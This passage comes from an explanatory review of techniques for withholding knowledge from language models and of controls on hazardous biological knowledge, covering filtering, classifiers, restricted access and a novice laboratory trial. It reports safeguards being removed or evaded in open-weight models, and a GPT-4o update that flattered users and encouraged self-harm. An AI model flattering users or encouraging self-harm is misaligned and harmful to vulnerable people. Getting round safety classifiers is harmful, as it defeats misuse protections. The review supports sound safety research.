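The drop in closed-book scores is hard to interpret because the knowledgeless model's questions also contained placeholders. Without a passage, even someone who knows where Obama was born can't say where PERSON74 was born. The program also can't restore a name that never appeared in the input. The model would therefore probably have scored badly even if it had stored some of the facts.

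A version of the test with real names left in would settle this. The paper's table of variations lists a closed-book average of 2.9% for such a version, but this is identical to the figure for the anonymised version, and the text discusses only results with evidence. A probe of the models' hidden states suggests that the reduction is real but incomplete. It identified which person or place a text concerned 78.4% of the time in the ordinary model and 52.1% in the knowledgeless one.

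Anonymisation also has to start early in training. When Cohen and colleagues continued training an ordinary model on anonymised text, its closed-book average fell only from 34.1% to 28.5%.

When given evidence, the knowledgeless models did better than the ordinary ones, and the advantage grew when the evidence was imperfect. In a pair trained on 10 billion tokens and given Wikipedia passages from a search program, the knowledgeless model answered 44.9% of Natural Questions correctly and the ordinary model 35.7%. The knowledgeless model also declined to answer more often, 19% of the time compared with 11%. In one example, the evidence neither supported nor contradicted a claim that Taylor Swift wrote a song about artificial intelligence. The ordinary model called the claim false, while the knowledgeless one answered that there wasn't enough information.

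Some of this advantage may come from the placeholders themselves. They mark every name in a passage, so when the answer is a person, the knowledgeless model has only a few candidates, while the ordinary model gets text with no names marked. When the researchers left the real names in, the knowledgeless model's FEVER score fell from 93.8 to 89.6.

General language ability doesn't seem to suffer. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the knowledgeless model with about a billion parameters averaged 65.8, compared with 64.4 for its ordinary counterpart. But the model loses its recall of named things in general, including the stable, harmless facts that people ask about most. Cohen and colleagues accept that it may do worse than an ordinary model when a search finds nothing useful.

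The method also works poorly for withholding a technical subject. The program replaces names of people, places, organisations, products and the like, but it has no category for diseases, genes or chemicals, and it leaves dates and quantities alone. It would barely change a textbook chapter on how viruses enter cells.

### Facts kept in a database

Another approach lets the model use facts without storing them in its weights. *SILO Language Models* (2023) describes a model trained only on text with permissive licences. Riskier text, such as copyrighted material, goes into a separate datastore. At each step of generation, a program finds passages in the datastore that resemble the text so far and blends the words that followed them into the model's prediction. If a publisher objects, the developer can delete its text from the datastore without changing the weights, which were never trained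 on it.

On their own, SILO's weights did poorly on subjects outside the licensed text. Adding the datastore closed much of the gap with Pythia, a model whose training wasn't limited to licensed text. But the developer can't remove anything the weights learned from the licensed text.

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, separated individual facts rather than whole documents. They used a language model to extract facts from Wikipedia as an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date and August 15th, 1769, and built a database of 54.6 million entries. Wherever one of these facts appeared in the training text, they inserted a lookup, made up of a query and the value that the database would return.

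The training loss leaves out the returned value, much as Rathi and Radford's loss masking left out medical words. The model is therefore trained to write a query for Napoleon's birth date and use the answer, but isn't directly trained to recall the date. When the finished model produces a query, a program finds the closest database entry and inserts its value into the text.

To make the model forget a fact, the developer deletes its entry. Zhao and colleagues tested this on a benchmark of 200 invented authors by deleting everything about 5% of them. A statistical test could not distinguish the resulting model from one never trained on those authors, and its other abilities were unaffected. For that experiment, the researchers adapted an existing model with about a billion parameters. The largest model they trained from scratch had 382 million.

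Switching off the whole database shows how much knowledge the model has stored in its weights anyway. The table includes results from *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), whose model stores short pieces of text instead of three-part facts and searches them with its hidden state instead of a written query. T-REx is part of LAMA, and PopQA contains questions about lesser-known subjects. FactScore is the percentage of claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supports.

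| Model and test | Ordinary model | With database | Database off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 382 million parameters, T-REx | 52.0 | 58.1 | 38.5 |
| Same model, FactScore | 14.0 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
| Feldman and colleagues, 360 million parameters, T-REx | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| Same model, TriviaQA | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| Same model, PopQA | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| Same model, SimpleQA Verified | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |

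Without its database, the first model still scored about three-quarters as high as the ordinary model on T-REx. Many of those answers were probably guesses. For example, one statement to complete is "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian", and the model gets credit if "actor" is among its first five choices. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that some knowledge stays in the weights. On PopQA, Feldman and colleagues' model did almost as well without its database as an ordinary model, but models this small know so few obscure facts that there was little to remove.

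Raeesi and Roed (2026) got a much lower figure for the same 382-million-parameter model in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*. They deleted a fact, along with any entries that stated it under other names, and asked the model about it with lookups on and off. In 12,228 such tests, the model gave the deleted answer 0.11% of the time with lookups off.

I think this figure understates how much knowledge the weights contain. The audit's settings encouraged the model to attempt lookups, and with retrieval disabled, those lookups seem to have returned the word "unknown". With "unknown" already in its context, the model is unlikely to produce the fact from memory. Feldman and colleagues blocked the lookup markers, which is a better test because their model had to answer from its weights.

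With lookups on, the model still gave the deleted answer 0.7% of the time using Zhao and colleagues' database, and up to 13.6% of the time using small databases that Raeesi and Roed built to make deletion difficult. For example, after they deleted the entry giving Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States, the model still answered correctly because it found another entry giving the city as the seat of government of the "Government of United States". The 13.6% is large given that the model answered only about 33% of the questions on this kind of database before any deletions. The retrieval program was also set to return the closest entry however poor the match, so a stricter setting might have recovered fewer deleted facts.

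Deleting facts from a database involves some of the same work as filtering training data, since someone has to find every entry that reveals the fact. Feldman and colleagues' largest database has 2.2 billion entries and stores each occurrence of a fact separately, so a famous date could have thousands of entries. Unlike with filtering, a developer who finds another copy can delete it immediately, without retraining the model.

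### Confining a subject to removable weights

An ordinary training step can change any of a model's weights. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed deciding in advance which weights each piece of text may change. They added spare units to a 28-million-parameter model and trained it on children's stories, directing what it learned from stories about forests and trees towards those units. They then deleted the units and briefly trained the model on other stories to repair any damage.

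Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version. For text $x$ from the forget domain, the training step becomes

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, m \odot \nabla L(\theta; x)$$

where $m$ is 1 for the weights set aside for that subject and 0 for all the others, and $\odot$ means that each weight's adjustment is multiplied by its own value of $m$. All the weights help to predict the text, but only the dedicated ones learn from it. For some of the text from the retain domain, the researchers set the dedicated weights to zero during training, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. When training ends, they set those weights to zero permanently.

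Like a filter, this method requires labels, but it seems to tolerate missing ones much better. When training a model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues directed only the word "California" to one position in the hidden states. Related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that position. Once part of a model specialises in a subject, other text on that subject tends to use and update the same part, an effect the researchers call absorption.

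Shilov and colleagues measured absorption in a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled, so it could change any of the weights. After they removed the dedicated weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. A filter that missed the same text would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data.

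This leakage shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. If this trend continued, it would ease the worry that larger models will learn more from whatever a filter misses. But even the largest of these models is tiny, and Spanish is unusually easy to separate from English because most of its words are different.

The researchers also tried removing biology from a model with removable weights, which had 254 million parameters and was trained on Wikipedia. For comparison, they trained one model without the articles labelled as biology, and another without those on medicine, chemistry and the environment as well. After the removal, the first model was worse at predicting biology than both comparison models, but better at the other three subjects than the model trained without them. It needed 5–6% more computing than an ordinary model to reach the same general performance.

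Removing the weights also made the knowledge about as hard to restore through further training as filtering did. Catching up with an ordinary model took 92 million tokens of biology text after either weight removal or strict filtering, compared with 85 million after weaker filtering and only 13 million after RMU. These results all measure how well the models predict text. Shilov and colleagues considered their models too small for a meaningful test on WMDP, so nobody knows how many biology questions the model could still answer.

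### Several subjects in one model

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave each subject its own removable module. Their main model has 800 million parameters and four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each module can be switched on or off, so one training run gives 16 possible combinations. A company could, for instance, switch on the virology module only for approved researchers.

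When this model trains on virology text, the virology module always learns from it, and the shared weights learn from it half the time. Letting the shared weights learn improves the model's knowledge of virology when the module is on, but leaves more of that knowledge in the model when the module is off. For a fifth of the general text, the researchers also switch on a random module, so that the shared weights learn to work with or without one.

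Roland and colleagues measure what remains with a compute ratio, which is the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss as the model being tested. This is roughly the inverse of Rathi and Radford's slowdown. A ratio of 1 means the model is as good as the ordinary one, and 0 would mean it had learned nothing useful.

In a trial of a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, removing the module for stories about deadlines left a ratio of 0.61. A filtered model, which had never trained on those stories, scored 0.65 because it could learn most of the same language from other stories. A low ratio therefore isn't always possible, and the fair comparison is with a filtered model. Topics that the researchers kept averaged 0.95 and the general stories scored 0.94, compared with 0.96 for filtering in both cases.

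The 800-million-parameter model also performed much like separately filtered models, on the subjects it kept and on those it lost. When some of the training text had no labels, removing subjects from it worked far better than filtering. Roland and colleagues then trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As with the medical and protein filters, the gap between restricted and ordinary models widened with size on the removed subjects and stayed small on the rest. This extends the trend a little past the largest protein model, which had 3 billion parameters.

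Their test of tamper resistance was mild and used only about half a million tokens of further training on each removed subject. They expect someone with much more data or computing power to recover part of the knowledge.

### Choosing between the designs

The next table compares what each design removes and what drawbacks it has. The figures for what remains come from different kinds of tests, so they can't be used to rank the designs.

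| Design | What a developer can remove | What remains | Cost to general ability | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymised training text | Facts about named things, all at once | 3.9% on LAMA, with names also missing from the questions | No clear loss on language tests | 3 billion parameters |
| Database of facts | Single facts, at any time | 38.5% on T-REx with the whole database off (ordinary model: 52.0%) | No clear loss on language tests, but lookups add computing | 382 million, trained from scratch |
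| Removable weights | Subjects chosen before training | About as much as after data filtering | 5–6% more computing in the Wikipedia test | 5 billion |

Removable weights seem the most useful option for a developer who wants to withhold a whole subject, mainly because they can handle unlabelled text. A database suits corrections and privacy requests, where someone wants a particular fact removed and the model would otherwise need retraining. With either method, a user can still paste the missing material into the context. Shilov and colleagues expect their model to use such text much as a filtered model does, and the knowledgeless models are designed to work from text supplied this way.

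None of these papers describes a frontier model built in any of these ways. Shilov and colleagues call their results a proof of concept and note that their models are orders of magnitude smaller than frontier systems, whose developers increasingly filter training data instead.

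## Which controls limit hazardous biological knowledge

Developers of the largest hosted models combine filtered training data with other controls. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run separate programs that check its inputs and outputs, and limit who can use the most capable versions. Models that could help someone do more harm need stronger controls, so the large companies set ability thresholds at which they add safeguards.

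According to Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningfully more help towards creating a known biological threat than they could have got without it. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers existing chemical and biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold covers novel ones. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Anthropic later put Claude Sonnet 5.5 in the same class and gave it the same protections against chemical and biological misuse.

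It is hard to tell whether a model has reached CB-2. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that the model couldn't replace the very specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need for a novel weapon. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the public evidence, noted how much this conclusion depends on tests that take a lot of human work.

All these thresholds concern how a model might help a person. A closed-book exam measures only part of that help, because the person may already have a search engine and may lack the skill to act on a correct answer. The table compares five controls a developer could use.

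| Control | What it removes | What it leaves | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking search | Documents the model would have fetched | Everything in the weights, and anything the user pastes in | The company can switch off its own tool | The user can connect another tool |
| Screening retrieved documents | Pages that the screen recognises as hazardous | Everything in the weights, and pages the screen misses | Depends on how good the screen is | The user can leave the screen out |
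| Filtering training data | Much of what the model would have learned from the deleted text | Related subjects, and the ability to use a document | Holds, even if someone steals the weights | Holds until someone trains the model further |
| Refusals and output classifiers | Answers to requests they recognise as dangerous | The knowledge itself | The company can keep improving them | The user can remove them |
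| Restricted access | Use by people without approval | Full ability for approved users | Holds while the company keeps the weights private | Ends when the company releases the weights |

### Blocking search and screening documents

Search makes models better at biology. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained a private version of gpt-oss, an open-weight model the company released in August 2025, to score as high as it could on biology tests. They attribute most of the improvement to the browsing tool and to the model no longer refusing. A company that hosts a model could withdraw the search tool, but this would also make the model less useful to students and doctors.

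Screening is a more selective control, in which the model can search but a program removes hazardous pages before they reach the context. OpenAI has used this kind of screen for a different purpose, to stop models from looking up test answers. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two biology tests, with 350 and 108 questions, that models took with browsing on. The testers removed any search results from a list of blocked websites. A classifier then flagged attempts that looked like cheating, and people reviewed everything it flagged.

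That much checking is practical for 458 questions. A company screening for hazardous biology would have to judge the pages retrieved for all its users, most of whom are asking about ordinary medicine or schoolwork. It would also have to catch every page that states a given fact, without a checked list like the one that made this possible for BrowseComp-Plus.

Neither control holds for open-weight models, since users can leave both out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that some unlearning methods stop a model from using a hazardous document, as circuit breaking did in *Deep Ignorance*, but that further training undoes the effect. Making the unlearning last is still an open problem.

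### OpenAI's data filter for gpt-oss

OpenAI filtered harmful text, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the training data for gpt-oss, reusing its filter from GPT-4o. It also roughly halved several other biology datasets. The larger gpt-oss model has 117 billion parameters, about 17 times as many as the *Deep Ignorance* models, so testing it could in principle show whether filtering still works at that size.

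The evidence is disappointing. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model whose biology data the company hadn't cut in the same way. The two scored about equally on general tests, so the researchers expected o4-mini to do better on biology. It did not, and they conclude that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". Casper and colleagues count this as a failure of filtering, to set against the successes in *Deep Ignorance* and Anthropic's experiment, and suggest that the result depends on how a developer builds the filter. (Casper and O'Brien both worked on *Deep Ignorance*.)

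Comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini is a weak test of filtering, because the difference that Wallace and colleagues point to is a halving of biology data, which is much milder than deletion. In Kandpal and colleagues' tests of BLOOM, accuracy on trivia questions rose by roughly ten points for each tenfold increase in relevant documents. At that rate, halving the documents would lower accuracy by about three points, which could easily be hidden by the other differences between the two models. A gpt-oss trained on unfiltered text would have been a better comparison, but an expensive one, since training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips.

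Anthropic looked into filtering its own models' training data and decided not to rely on it as a safeguard against chemical and biological weapons. Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at the company, explained why on X. Removing only text directly about such weapons had small effects. Broader filtering had mixed results, and making it work would probably have required removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became far less useful to scientists. Wei also expects stored knowledge to matter less as models do more of their own research with tools.

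Wei gave no figures. One of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers replied that it was hard to judge the claim without knowing how carefully Anthropic had built its filter, which tests it had used, and whether it had replaced the deleted documents with harmless biology. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, this replacement prevented most of the damage to ordinary biology knowledge. Both may be right, because Anthropic's models are far more capable than those in the experiments. A filter that lowers a weak model's test scores to near chance might still leave a stronger model above CB-1.

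### What the gpt-oss tests measured

OpenAI ran its main biology tests on gpt-oss with browsing turned on. This is sensible for estimating risk, since anyone who downloads the model can connect it to a search engine. But the scores combine knowledge stored in the model's weights with information found online, so they can't be used to measure the stored knowledge alone.

On long questions about biological threats, gpt-oss and OpenAI's hosted models could browse, but the rival open-weight models Kimi K2, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek R1 could not. This made gpt-oss look stronger. OpenAI wanted to know whether gpt-oss would add much to what open-weight models could already do, and it concluded that on most tests some existing model came close. Browsing would probably have brought the rivals closer still, so the uneven conditions strengthen that conclusion. SecureBio, a non-profit that OpenAI hired to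 run further tests, did give DeepSeek R1 a browsing tool, and the specially trained gpt-oss beat it by only about 3–5 points.

The specially trained gpt-oss was very good at answering written questions about biology but did worse at finding faults in laboratory procedures. For one test, scientists wrote out 52 procedures they had used themselves that were not available online, then described what would happen if someone got a step wrong. The models had to identify the mistake. Every model scored below 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Search and data filtering have little effect on this kind of knowledge because nobody had published it.

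OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the specially trained version didn't reach the High capability level. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed how OpenAI tested for this, but did not assess whether the company should have released the weights. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the model, because many harmful capabilities depend on combining knowledge about the world and their extra training was better suited to improving reasoning.

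### Refusals and output classifiers

A refusal withholds a model's knowledge without removing it. The released gpt-oss scored about zero on the long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. OpenAI also tested a version that didn't refuse, and that version beat the expert baseline of about 20%. A score of zero on a test like this is therefore not evidence that a training-data filter worked.

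On a hosted model, the company can add classifiers, which are separate programs that read each request or answer and block the dangerous ones. Their main advantage is that the company can update them quickly, without changing the model, if someone finds a way around them. A gap in a data filter, by contrast, may not show until the end of a long training run. Wei gives this as the reason that Anthropic prefers classifiers. Classifiers also act on the whole conversation, so they can block an answer that the model found through search and never had in its weights.

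A classifier can only block what it recognises, and it will also block some legitimate questions. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which more than 100 researchers and officials contributed to, warns that models with advanced biological and chemical abilities are reaching the public with safeguards that people can consistently get around. If the dangerous text was filtered out of a hosted model's training data, a user who gets past the classifier will get less from the model. Wei acknowledges this advantage and adds that filtering would also help if someone stole the weights.

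For open-weight models, these controls offer very little protection. Casper and colleagues report that people have published thousands of open-weight text models modified to disable their safeguards.

### Restricted access and trusted users

Some of the people who most need a model's knowledge of dangerous biology work on vaccines and disease. A company can give them more access than it gives the public. In September 2026 Anthropic released one model at two levels of safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The safeguards on Fable, the version for general use, block certain biology tasks. Both versions have the same knowledge in their weights, so access to it depends on Fable's safeguards and on who can use Mythos.

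A company could instead keep the knowledge out of the public model. The *Deep Ignorance* researcher who replied to Wei suggested training one model on filtered data for general use, then training a copy further on the removed text for biologists who register in advance. He thought the filtered model would be enough for more than 99% of users. This would cost much less than training two models from scratch. But the second model would still contain the hazardous knowledge, so the company would have to protect its weights.

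The company could instead give trusted users the filtered model and a private database of the missing papers. It could see which documents each person retrieved, remove a paper at any time, and withdraw someone's access without changing the model. Someone who stole the weights would not get the knowledge in those papers. The removable modules that Roland and colleagues tested could serve the same users, but the full set of weights would contain the knowledge.

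The filtered *Deep Ignorance* models could use a single passage well, but a working virologist would need a model that could find and weigh many papers. The database also doesn't stop an approved user from copying the papers. All three arrangements need a reliable way to decide whom to trust, and trusting the wrong person exposes whatever the other controls were protecting.

None of this carries over to open-weight models after release. Casper and colleagues recommend letting a small group test a model first and watching for unexpected uses, but the restriction ends when the weights become public. They contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company reversed an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a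 month.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

All of these controls assume that a model's knowledge would help someone in practice. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

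Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a type of virus used in gene therapy. The judges didn't know which participants had used a language model.

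| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Same task, people who attended at least 35 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The forecasters had expected language models to more than double the success rate, but the trial detected no difference on the main measure. Only nine people completed the core tasks, and two more successes in the language-model group would have put that group ahead. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result rules out very large effects on novices like these, but not moderate ones.

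There are signs of a moderate effect. People with language models did better on four of the five tasks and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

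The models in the trial had outperformed experts on written biology tests, yet about 95% of the people who used them failed to complete the core tasks. Some of the difficulty was physical. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because a video can show what a technique looks like. The models also often suggested the wrong sequences and materials when people asked for help assembling DNA, though they could produce step-by-step instructions for growing cells. A novice may not notice such mistakes or know what to ask next.

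Because both groups could search, the trial measured how much a language model helps people who already have the internet. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a similar, earlier Anthropic trial, in which groups of 8–10 people had up to two days to write a plan. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Neither trial compared filtered models with unfiltered ones or took search away, so neither can show how much filtering training data or withholding search would have reduced the help. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests an upper limit on what further controls on its models could have prevented, since those models, with their classifiers off, made success only about 1.4 times as likely. Some of them had probably trained on filtered data, as GPT-4o had, so a completely unfiltered model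 might have helped more.

That ceiling applies to novices using the models of mid-2025. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 arrived in the last weeks of the trial, and newer models make fewer mistakes and can work with specialised biology tools. People have also had more practice using language models since then. But the participants had a laboratory and materials that a real novice would have to obtain, and they never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case.

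### Whether a filtered model would search as well

Critics of filtering most often object that search makes it pointless, because a model can look up the facts it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could run the same search without the model. The laboratory trial gives this reply some support, since even models that already knew a lot of biology added only modestly to what people could do with the internet alone.

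A company that hosts a model and lets it search needs classifiers to stop it from passing on dangerous material it finds. A perfect classifier would also block dangerous answers from the weights, so filtering the training data would add nothing. With an imperfect classifier, filtering leaves less for a user to extract when the classifier fails, but only to the extent that the model can't easily find the same material through search.

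Whether filtering the training data still limits a model that has search depends on how well the model can search for a subject it doesn't know. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts are better than non-experts at finding answers in their own field, and that the same may be true of language models. To their knowledge, nobody has tested this directly in large models. The LiveBrowseComp experiments provide some indirect evidence for it. Their agents based most of their queries on their own reasoning, and a filtered model would have fewer good guesses to start from. It might not know the right term to search for, or recognise the right paper when it appeared.

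But a capable model could learn the vocabulary from the first few pages it read and then search again, as someone new to a field does more slowly. Filtering might then make a search take 20 queries instead of five without changing the final answer, and the extra queries would matter less as search agents became faster and cheaper.

An experiment could settle much of this by giving the same search engine to two models that differ only in whether their training data contained the subject, then setting them tasks that require several papers. The *Deep Ignorance* models differ in this way but are probably too weak to carry out long searches. The subject could be harmless, such as the medicine that Rathi and Radford filtered. If the filtered model did much worse, filtering would protect against more than closed-book tests suggest. If the two did equally well, filtering would add very little protection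 when a developer gives the model open search.

### Recommendations and rules

For biological and chemical security, the Singapore Consensus recommends more studies of how much models help a would-be attacker, and practical limits on acceptable risk. It also calls for filters that developers can share to keep weapons-related text out of training data, ways to remove dangerous knowledge durably from open-weight models, and tests of whether people can easily train it back in. For open-weight models, it describes data filtering as "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release".

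According to the paper, these measures probably won't be enough, because prevention alone can't be relied on once a model's weights are public. It recommends also preparing for misuse, including by screening commercial orders for synthetic DNA in more countries. Because this screening checks physical materials, it works the same way whether the customer learned what to order from a language model, a search engine or a textbook.

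The document sets research priorities but isn't binding, and no binding rule appears to require developers to filter hazardous biology from their training data. Casper and colleagues say that blocking risky sources is common but not standardised, and they complain that developers often don't report how much data they removed or how much computing they used to remove it. They knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had published tests of what it could do after deliberately harmful training. For most other open-weight models, outsiders would have to run those tests after the weights were public.
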